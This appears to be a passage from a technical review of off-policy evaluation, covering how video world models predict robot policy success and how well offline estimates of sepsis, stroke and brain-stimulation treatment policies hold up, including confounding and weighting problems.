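Suppose the video model places a cup two centimeters left of where the real cup would be. In a closed loop, the policy can see the cup there and adjust its grasp, while in a replay the gripper closes where the real cup was and misses. But a closed loop can expose problems that a replay would hide. If the model blurs a handle, for example, the policy may reach for the wrong object.

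A replay also requires having already run the policy on the robot, so it can show whether the video model is accurate but can't predict how an untested policy will perform. The recorded actions may even reveal the outcome. A robot that misses an object often reaches for it again, so a video model could learn that a second reach usually means the first one failed.

### Agreement with real robots

Three studies from 2026 compared simulated success rates with real ones:

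| Video model | Policies | Tasks | Real trials | Method | Pearson correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAVER, fine-tuned | 2 | 5 | 20 per task | Replay | 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| HF-WM | 6 | 90 matched sessions | 540 | Replay | 0.98 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| ProWorld | 3 | 4 | 200 | Closed loop | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |

The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only 6 to 12 points.

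In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose robot policy and a fine-tuned version of it on tasks such as stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. People judged the generated videos. The replays used the arm's recorded joint positions instead of its commands, so the model mainly had to predict what happened to the objects.

Before fine-tuning on these tasks, WEAVER had a correlation of 0.56 and a typical error of 36 percentage points, and it tended to underestimate success. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.86 (0.87 for Spearman) and reduced the error to 19 points. It took 250 real trials, 50 per task, enough to test two and a half policies directly at 20 trials per task. Fine-tuning therefore saves robot time only if engineers then use the model to evaluate several policies on the same tasks.

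In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their HF-WM model on six policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of policies on real robots. The success rates estimated from GPT-5's judgments of the videos were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, the best result of the three. But this was a replay, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be if the policies had to act on the generated images.

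ProWorld provides better evidence for predicting how untested policies will perform, because the policies tested in it chose every action from generated images and joint positions. In the same test, two other video models, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 3 Nano, had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.67. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned ProWorld on recordings of the same robot and tasks, so the result may not carry over to new tasks. Each combination of policy and task also had only about 17 real trials, so a measured success rate of 50% could be off by about 24 points in either direction.

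In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. The team's simulator, built on Google's Veo video generator, predicted the policies' relative performance in familiar scenes and in scenes with new objects or backgrounds.

Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the later version of Quevedo and colleagues' work, gives a correlation of 0.78 with real success rates.

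The correlations for WEAVER and ProWorld pool several tasks, so, like Adyen's weekly correlations, they may be high partly because some tasks are easier than others. HF-WM's correlation does not have this problem because it is calculated from each policy's average over the same 90 sessions.

### Mean maximum rank violation

Robotics researchers often report *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures how much the ranking errors matter. For each policy, the analyst finds all the other policies that the estimates place on the wrong side of it, and records the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these differences over all $K$ policies:

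$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq i}\;|s_i-s_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the estimates put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}],$$

where $s_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four policies succeed 20%, 50%, 52% and 80% of the time. If the estimates swap only the two middle policies, MMRV is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1 percentage point. If they swap only the two worst, MMRV is (30 + 30 + 0 + 0)/4 = 15 points. Kendall correlation is 0.67 in both cases, because it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally.

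Fine-tuning reduced WEAVER's MMRV from 15.5 points to 3.5. HF-WM's MMRV was 0.2 points, all from a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90 sessions.

### Why a high correlation can hide a wrong success rate

Suppose the video model and the judge together turn a share $f$ of real failures into apparent successes, and a share $g$ of real successes into apparent failures. A policy with a real success rate of $s$ then has an estimated success rate of

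$$\hat s = (1-g)\,s + f\,(1-s) = f + (1-f-g)\,s.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, this is a rising straight line. Without random variation, the correlation is then exactly 1 and MMRV is zero, however inaccurate the individual estimates are.

ProWorld's results roughly follow such a line. Wang and colleagues fitted one to the 12 combinations of policy and task, both for the full model and for a version trained without simulated failures:

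| Real success rate | Estimate without failure data | Estimate with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

The fitted line for the full model has an intercept of 10.5 percentage points and a slope of 0.82. If the formula above is right, about 11% of failures became successes in the simulator and about 7% of successes became failures. Adding the failure data cut the share of false successes by more than a third but raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95.

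According to the line, the simulator overestimates the success rates of policies that succeed less than about 58% of the time and underestimates those of better policies. Suppose a team's current policy succeeded in 85% of real trials, and a new policy's true success rate is 90%. The simulator would put the new policy at about 84%, so the improvement would look like a slight loss. The team could avoid this by simulating both policies, or by estimating the line from policies with known success rates and using it to correct the new policy's simulated rate. Both remedies assume that the simulator makes the same kinds of errors for the old and new policies.

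Quevedo and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails. They compared their video model with LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, so these are not real-robot results. They tested a policy called OpenVLA, which had produced some of the model's training data, and versions of it with random noise added to the actions:

| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Estimate from the video model |
|---|---|---|
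| Original, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| Noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| Noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| Noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The paper reports that the model correctly ranked the noisy policies and, for the original policy, the groups of tasks. But in the combined table, the model rated a policy that usually fails slightly above one that succeeds two thirds of the time. The standard error for the least noisy policy was 15 points, so the order of the top two estimates is uncertain, but the model still missed a difference of 58 points.

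The model's training data showed how the original policy behaves, but not how the noisy versions do. The model estimated a success rate of 50% when the true rate was 9%, so it must have turned at least 45% of the failures into successes. A developer testing an unusual new policy could get a similarly inflated estimate.

### Hallucinated grasps and drifting scenes

Video models often show failed actions as successful because their training recordings contain few failures. If a gripper closes beside a banana and then rises, a model trained mostly on successful grasps may show the banana rising with it. Quevedo and Sharma (2026) acknowledge in *WorldGym* that highly realistic interaction with objects remains difficult, although their model reproduces the robot's own movements faithfully.

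Tu and colleagues measured this weakness by using a separate model to infer the robot's actions from generated videos. They compared the inferred actions with the ones they had given the video model. For OSCAR, one of the strongest earlier models, the error was 60% higher on failed trials than on successful ones. They also found that task instructions could make a video model show what the text described instead of what the actions would cause, so they gave HF-WM the same generic sentence for every robot video.

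Developers can teach a model about failure in several ways. Wang and colleagues replayed successful grasps in a physics simulator with the arm slightly out of position. They kept the trials in which the object barely left the table and added them to ProWorld's training data. HF-WM learned without any videos of the failures it was meant to predict. Tu and colleagues altered recorded actions, for example by reopening the gripper after a grasp, and had the model generate several outcomes. They rewarded the model for videos that followed the actions and looked physically plausible. Before this training, the model could show a cup hanging in the air after the gripper released it.

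As in other fitted models of the environment, errors also build up over a trial. Suppose each round of image generation has a 1% chance of a serious error, such as an object disappearing. The chance of at least one such error is 22% over 25 rounds, about the length of ProWorld's four main tasks. It rises to 55% over 80 rounds, and most tasks in a second ProWorld test took longer than that. Wang and colleagues report that objects still deform and scenes drift in exceptionally long trials.

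Drift may partly explain why simulators underestimate good policies. If the towel in a simulated trial dissolves into the table, a policy that would have put it in a basket can't do so, and a judge will record a failure. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues try to limit drift by making training conditions more like those of a long simulated trial. They also give the judge a rubric intended to keep the video model's errors from affecting the verdict.

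### Similar success rates, different failures

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether video models reproduce both how often policies fail and how they fail. In the main experiment, the researchers ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, with 50 trials for each policy on each task. They then repeated the trials in closed loop in seven video models. Because the reference was RoboTwin, the experiment doesn't directly measure agreement with real robots.

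Two experts labeled each failure by type and by the stage of the task at which it happened. A *planning failure* means that the robot chose the wrong object or the wrong order of steps. An *execution failure* means that it tried the right step but, for example, dropped the object. Zhang and colleagues correlated the results across the five policies within each task and then averaged over tasks, so differences in task difficulty could not inflate the correlations:

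| Simulator | Success rate | Type of failure | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, run a second time | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

DW05 was by far the best at comparing policies' success rates, but it was almost useless for comparing where policies fail. Chance can't explain this, because repeating the trials in RoboTwin gave similar results. The models' error in estimating how common each type of failure was averaged 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the second RoboTwin run.

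A policy can have similar success rates in two simulators but fail at different stages, as one did when arranging three blocks by size. It failed at an identified stage in 88% of trials in RoboTwin and 86% in DW05. It failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin trials but only 20% of DW05 trials, where the other failures were spread over reaching, moving, placing and later grasps.

A team using DW05 might therefore work on the wrong problem or miss a real improvement. If a new version of the policy always grasped the small block, it would avoid the failure that ended 66% of the RoboTwin trials, but in DW05 at most 20% of the trials could benefit. So a simulator can estimate the current policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about the next version's.

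Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy much less reliable. They moved, turned or resized an object until the success rate in RoboTwin changed by at least 30 percentage points between neighboring settings. After choosing 60 such pairs of settings, they measured the success rates again with new trials to avoid selection bias.

The best video model for each kind of change identified the less reliable setting in 69% of cases for position, 59% for rotation and 76% for size. In 95% of all comparisons, the models underestimated how much the success rate changed. In one example, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

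On similar tests in LIBERO, no model identified the less reliable setting in more than 18% of cases, partly because a predicted tie counted as wrong and models sometimes predicted failure in both settings. For instance, one policy's success rate in LIBERO fell from 100% to 70% when a book was turned from 40 to 50 degrees, but three of the models predicted 0% at both angles.

These results don't show whether a video model with a correlation as high as ProWorld's would have the same problem, since even DW05's correlation was only 0.60. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on expert demonstrations, which probably contained few failures. Training on failures, as ProWorld and HF-WM did, might help, but the comparison included neither model.

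The benchmark also includes 400 trials on a real humanoid robot, which swept up trash and collected clothes. In six video models, the frequency of each type of failure differed from the real frequency by an average of 9 to 24 percentage points. A2World was best at comparing where the policies failed when sweeping, with a correlation of 0.47, but its correlation for collecting clothes was only 0.05. Each task had only four policies, so neither correlation is precise.

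## Sepsis treatment in intensive care

Researchers have used hospital records to produce many estimates of how well sepsis treatment policies would perform, but they have hardly any results from deployed policies to compare those estimates with. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by severe infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each a given patient needs. The best-known policy for choosing these doses is the AI Clinician, whose estimated results were much better than doctors' results.

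### How the AI Clinician chooses doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the policy from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other units in the United States. They developed the policy as follows:

1. Take up to 72 hours of each patient's record and divide it into four-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
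2. Group similar blocks into 750 patient states.
3. Divide the fluid volume and the vasopressor dose into five levels each, which gives 25 combinations. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave.
4. Count how often each combination led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. Assign a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, then find the combination with the highest expected reward in each state.

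The second database didn't record 90-day survival, so the test used survival to hospital discharge. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

### An estimate that implies very few deaths

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value by self-normalized importance sampling. The AI Clinician is deterministic, so to avoid weights of zero they evaluated a softened version that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and takes some other action 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but many have weights close to zero. If the 1% is split equally among the other 24 actions, each disagreement with the recommendation makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would,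 assuming clinicians were equally likely to take either action.

They built 500 candidate policies, each from a different random 80% of the Boston patients, and estimated each policy's performance on the remaining 20%. They found a 95% lower confidence bound for each estimate by recalculating it on many random resamples of the patients, a method called *bootstrapping*. They chose the policy with the highest bound. Testing that policy on the second database removed the selection bias from picking the best of 500.

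On the second database, where hospital mortality was 16.4%, the policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. With rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8% if we ignore discounting. But the study discounted future rewards by 1% per block. Over 14 blocks, the average length of a Boston record, this lowers the implied mortality to about 2%. The estimate therefore implies that changing the doses of two existing treatments would prevent at least half of all deaths. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to lower sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed.

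The middle half of the bootstrap estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7. This narrow range isn't reassuring, because bootstrapping only resamples the patients in the log and can't show the effect of missing patients or unrecorded factors.

### Why lower mortality at matching doses is not a test

Komorowski and colleagues also compared the doses that patients received with the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended. Mortality was lowest when the two matched and rose as the doses given moved further above or below the recommendation. Doctors chose the doses for medical reasons, so the patients whose doses matched may have been healthier to begin with, and their lower mortality doesn't establish that the recommended doses helped them survive.

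*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), co-written by three of the AI Clinician's developers, showed how misleading this comparison can be. The group trained its own sepsis policy on Boston records and plotted mortality against the dose gap, then did the same for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never gave either drug. All three policies produced U-shaped curves with the lowest mortality near a gap of zero, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

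For a policy of never treating, the dose gap is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive more drug and die more often, so mortality is lowest where the gap is zero.

The learned policy's curve looked similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical dose at every level except the highest was close to zero on the graph's scale. When the policy recommended one of these lower levels, its dose gap was almost the same as if it had recommended a dose of zero.

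Averaging the gap over a patient's stay also lets differences in opposite directions cancel out. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, acknowledge that a patient who received a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little would count as a perfect match. They add that the total absolute difference in dose gives a different result.

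### How few patients carry the weight

Importance sampling is meant to correct for the differences between patients, but it needs patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged only 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay includes fewer decisions by clinicians that could differ from the policy's recommendations.

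Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients from start to finish. Matches are therefore rare largely because the records are long, and not only because policies recommend unusual actions.

If the 25 patients had equal weights and the cohort's average mortality of 21%, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Unequal weights would make it larger. These figures are for the policy that Gottesman and colleagues trained, not for the softened version of the published AI Clinician.

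Komorowski and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician mostly recommends treatments that doctors used. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients received the recommended combination. That is reasonable coverage for one decision but not for a sequence of them. Even if doctors chose the recommended treatment half the time in every block, only about one patient in 16,000 would receive it for 14 blocks.

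The estimators also differed on which policy was best. A doubly robust estimator suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors', while step-wise, self-normalized importance sampling suggested that it was best never to treat anyone. A fitted model of the environment valued the learned policy at about 70, even though, with that study's discount factor, a value of about 50 would mean that every patient survived a stay of ordinary length.

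The recommendations were unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concludes that hospital records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatment strategies.

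### The dispute over never treating

The original AI Clinician results contain the same anomaly. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that for most of the 500 models, giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argue that when a policy disagrees with the doctors about a very sick patient, importance sampling gives that patient little weight, so a bad outcome hardly lowers the policy's estimated value.

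Komorowski and colleagues reply that the evaluation excludes patients whose doctors treated them differently from the policy's recommendation, whatever the outcome. They say that a policy of never treating looks good because its estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest patients. They argue that the AI Clinician can't benefit from this effect because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do.

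Disagreement alone doesn't create a bias. If the 750 states captured everything relevant about how sick patients were, and every state included some untreated patients, the weights would correct for untreated patients being healthier. The implausible estimate for never treating suggests that at least one of these conditions failed. The AI Clinician's 84.5 came from the same estimator and states, so its tendency to recommend vasopressors isn't enough to make that figure trustworthy.

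Jeter and colleagues also trained a similar policy on 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both drugs, using one-hour time steps. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on a small part of their data, and that one patient proves little. They also state that the AI Clinician is nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

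Their reply includes a test of the fitted model of patients. In 2.5 million simulated stays, the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the real 22.5%. But the simulated patients were treated according to the doctors' policy, so the test shows that the model works where data are plentiful. It doesn't show what would happen to patients under the AI Clinician's policy.

### How confounding fools every estimator at once

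Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts. Half are mildly ill and half severely ill, which the doctors can see at the bedside but don't record. The drug lowers everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, and the doctors give it mainly to the severely ill:

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 400 | 180 (45%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
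| All patients, as recorded | 500 | 185 (37%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

If everyone received the drug, 25% would die, and if nobody did, 30% would. But the drug looks harmful in the records, where 37% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients died. Actual mortality was 27.5%, so never giving the drug would appear to cut deaths by about a third, when it would really raise mortality to 30%.

The main estimators all give the same wrong answer:

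- Importance sampling estimates a propensity of 0.5 for each action, because half of the patients with this chart received the drug. Each untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated mortality without the drug is 18%.
- The direct method predicts a mortality of 18% for any untreated patient with this chart.
- The doubly robust estimator adds the average weighted error of those predictions, which is zero, and also returns 18%.
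- Fitted Q evaluation is the same as the direct method when there is only one decision.

Agreement among off-policy estimators is not evidence that they are accurate, because they all compare the same treated and untreated patients without data on which of them were severely ill.

If the doctors had recorded severity, each mildly ill untreated patient would have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each severely ill one a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate would be (40 × 1.25 + 50 × 5)/1,000, or 30%, which is correct. But even if doctors record severity, compressing 48 variables into 750 states can put mildly and severely ill patients in the same state, which has the same effect as not recording the difference.

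In this example, confounding favors policies that use less of a drug. It could therefore have made the AI Clinician's lower fluid doses look better than they were and its higher vasopressor doses look worse. The net effect on the estimate is unknown.

### When a record mixes causes with effects

Dividing a record into four-hour blocks can also hide the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure averages 55 for an hour, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure averages 75 for the next three hours. The average for the block is 70, above the usual target of 65, so the record shows a vasopressor given to a patient with acceptable blood pressure.

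Jeter and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them if the records pair a dose with the blood pressure measured after the drug took effect. This misalignment also distorts the evaluation. If a doctor gave the drug at a pressure of 55 and the pressure rose to 70, the dose is counted as a response to 70 when the propensities are estimated. A deployed system would have to make its recommendation before the drug had raised the pressure.

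Komorowski and colleagues tested one version of this problem. Records list a laboratory result under the time staff took the sample, although doctors see it later. When the researchers delayed the results of the slower laboratory tests by four hours, the AI Clinician's estimated value barely changed, at 85.1. But this check didn't cover blood pressure, which can change within minutes, and it used the same estimator.

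A simulated trial in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that policies trained on data grouped into evenly spaced time blocks can adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. Standard evaluation can't detect this weakness if the evaluation data are grouped the same way, so a harmful policy could look good enough to justify a clinical trial.

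### Checking whether the weights make patients comparable

Medical statisticians often check *covariate balance*, which is how similar the characteristics of treated and untreated patients are after weighting. In the example above, correct weights make the 100 mildly ill treated patients count as 100 × 5 = 500 and the 400 severely ill ones as 400 × 1.25 = 500. The untreated group also becomes half mild and half severe, so the two groups balance.

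Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the sepsis problem that the AI Clinician made popular. They kept the four-hour blocks, the 25 dose combinations and the limit of 18 decisions, but described patients by their measurements instead of assigning each one to one of 750 states. They estimated the propensities with standard machine-learning models, then compared patients who had received different sequences of treatments.

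With plain weights, balance on the test data improved only for the first two decisions. For fluids alone, with five possible doses, it improved for the first four. The number of possible treatment sequences explains much of this. Three decisions with 25 options each allow 15,625 sequences, almost one for every patient in the AI Clinician's Boston data.

Spear and colleagues show that capping or normalizing the weights produced a largely illusory improvement in balance over the whole stay. After enough decisions, every weight reaches the cap. All patients then have the same weight, so the comparison is the same as an unweighted one.

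The researchers also found that imbalance exceeded the customary threshold of 0.25. That result is less informative, because they divided each difference by its standard error rather than, as is usual, by the standard deviation of the patients' characteristics. Even in perfectly balanced groups, chance alone would make their measure average about 0.8. They conclude that either the existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the available balance checks don't work for long sequences.

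Even passing the check wouldn't rule out confounding. In the example of the 1,000 patients, all the charts are identical, so every recorded characteristic balances perfectly, yet the estimates point in the wrong direction.

### A stroke policy whose apparent gain shrank

Stroke treatment involves fewer decisions, so it avoids some of these difficulties. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry from 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted since 2018. Each patient had two decision points, one during acute care and one at discharge, with six treatment options. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

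Importance sampling was impractical even with only two decisions. Its effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients if the same share applied to the whole group. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q evaluation, with 15 combinations of training and test data, and estimated the difference in value between the learned policy and the doctors:

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p-value |
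|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability adjusted for expected outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |

For the adjustment, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from information recorded before treatment. The new reward is the predicted score minus the actual score. If the model predicts a 4 and the patient ends up at 3, the reward is positive, even though the patient is still disabled. If the predicted and actual scores are both 1, the reward is zero, because the good outcome was expected.

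Rhee concludes that the standard reward mostly measured how sick patients were at the start, and that this showed up in the estimate as a false benefit of the policy. The same adjustment reduced an apparent improvement in disability after one year from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

The shrinkage is a good reason to distrust the original gain, but Rhee's explanation is incomplete. Two policies evaluated on the same patients start from the same expected outcomes, so subtracting those expectations doesn't change the true difference between two fixed policies. If the estimated difference shrinks, either the regression was inaccurate or the comparison changed in some other way. In this study, the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and excellent recovery, and Rhee trained a new policy for each reward. The adjustment also can't remove the effect of a factor missing from the records.

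All the estimated gains were small. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in the table's units, so the largest three-month gain was about 0.06 points and the fully adjusted one about 0.015. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, which Rhee estimates at no more than 27%.

The *E-value*, a standard check for confounding, estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong factor could do so. But Rhee calculated it by dividing the gain by its standard error, so a tiny gain can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough. The E-value is therefore poor evidence that the gain was real.

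### What external validation measured in OVISS

The 2025 OVISS study, published in *JAMA*, examined when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for sepsis patients already receiving norepinephrine. The study derived a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. In the validation data, self-normalized importance sampling estimated a higher expected reward for the rule than for the doctors' decisions. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment resembled the rule's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital than the others (95% interval 9% to 27%).

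External validation here means that the researchers applied the rule to old records from other hospitals, where nobody had used it to treat patients. Repeating the analysis elsewhere makes it less likely that the rule depends on quirks of the California data, but it doesn't protect against confounding that all the hospitals share. The comparison between patients whose treatment did and didn't match the rule resembles the AI Clinician's dose-gap analysis. It is more careful because it adjusts for recorded differences, but it is not randomized.

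### The AI Clinician at the bedside

Imperial College London has planned two studies of the AI Clinician in working hospitals, known as XP1 and XP2:

| | XP1 | XP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Batches of data from recent patients, shown to off-duty doctors | Computers at the bedside in four London intensive care units |
| Planned participants | 15 | 64, in separate groups of patients and doctors |
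| Purpose | Test safety and connect the system to live records | Test whether the system can run in real time |
| Could the advice affect patients? | No | Possibly, through their doctors |

*AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes XP1 in the past tense. The figure of 15 participants comes from a separate summary, *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, which appears to describe the same study. According to a 2026 copy of its registry entry, XP2 had not started enrolling and was an observational feasibility study that would prepare for a large randomized trial.

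Neither study was designed to measure whether patients survive more often under the policy. XP1 couldn't have measured this, because the doctors who saw the recommendations weren't treating the patients. XP2 is too small, and its entry describes no randomized comparison group. The estimated value of 84.5 therefore still can't be checked against outcomes from deployment.

Other studies have examined the AI Clinician's safety and how doctors respond to it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed the system against four defined hazards in sepsis treatment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's advice changes prescriptions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* gave clinicians in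 a physical simulation both safe and deliberately unsafe recommendations.

These experiments matter for off-policy evaluation because the policy a hospital deployed would differ from the one that Komorowski and colleagues evaluated. Komorowski and colleagues assumed that patients would receive the recommended dose 99% of the time. In practice, doctors would accept some recommendations and reject others. The value of that combined policy could be higher if doctors rejected dangerous advice, or lower if they rejected unfamiliar advice that was correct.

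A randomized trial could test the large predicted benefit fairly quickly. If the system cut hospital mortality from 16% to 8%, a trial with about 255 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A reduction from 16% to 14% would still save many lives, but detecting it would take about 5,000 patients in each group.

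## Brain stimulation, insulin and tutoring: estimates followed by trials

Researchers have evaluated a few other medical and teaching policies offline and then run them on people. A trial tests the offline estimate only if both concern the same policy, similar people and the same measure of success. The main studies meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Policy in the trial | People in the trial | Outcome in the trial |
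|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation | Same as in the estimate | Same patients | Same |
| Tutoring | Same | Later students on the same course | Same |
| Insulin dosing | Doctors could reject its doses | New patients at one of the same hospitals | Different |
| Health coaching | No trial | – | – |

### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional devices keep the pulses at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as impaired speech. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies that adjust the strength every two seconds in response to brain signals.

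Four patients took part, each with six target policies. The logs came from a random controller, a hand-tuned controller and early learned policies. The researchers measured each target policy's true value by running it in the clinic for more than 100 minutes over more than ten sessions.

Each session ended with a score that combined the patient's satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 10 (50%), the speed of their hand grasps (25%) and their tremor (25%). The logged sessions had the same kind of score, so the estimates and outcomes are closely comparable. But clinicians had already screened out any policy that looked risky or ineffective, so the comparison can't show whether an estimator would have detected a harmful one. Short sessions in a clinic also don't show how a policy would perform over weeks at home.

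### Why patients' ratings are hard to predict

The device can also calculate a reward from brain signals every two seconds. It subtracts 1 point when a rhythm linked to Parkinson's disease is too strong, and up to 0.2 points depending on how strong the stimulation is. The patient gives one rating after at least 300 decisions, so the rating doesn't show which decisions helped. It may also depend on medication, recent activity and personal preferences, which the brain signals don't fully reflect.

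A single late score is also particularly hard to estimate with importance sampling, because its weight is the product of all 300 or more decision weights. These are good reasons to expect ratings to be harder to predict than signal rewards, but the published errors are only for the clinic score, so they don't show how much harder.

The signal reward was a poor substitute for the clinic score. The Pearson correlation between the two, calculated across each patient's six policies, ranged from −0.60 to −0.28. Gao, Gao and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the signal rewards being negative and the clinic scores positive, but that can't be the reason, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a correlation.

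The values for individual policies suggest a better explanation, which is that a policy could earn a good signal reward while doing too little for the patient, because weak stimulation incurs little penalty under that reward. For every patient, the policy with the lowest clinic score had the second-highest signal reward. Choosing the policy with the highest signal reward would have given each patient a clinic score at most 5% below the best, but choosing the runner-up would have given a score 22% to 58% below the best.

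### Spreading the score over the session

To make the clinic score easier to estimate, Gao, Gao and colleagues trained a neural network to divide it into a reward for each decision in the session. After discounting, the rewards have to add up to the original score, and similar decisions in similar situations should get similar rewards. Standard estimators can then use these rewards as if the patient had given feedback every two seconds.

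The table compares this method with assigning the whole score to the last decision. The figures are averages over the four patients:

| Estimator | Error, score at the end | Error, score spread out | Spearman, score at the end | Spearman, score spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise importance sampling | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| State weighting | 2.28 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
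| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

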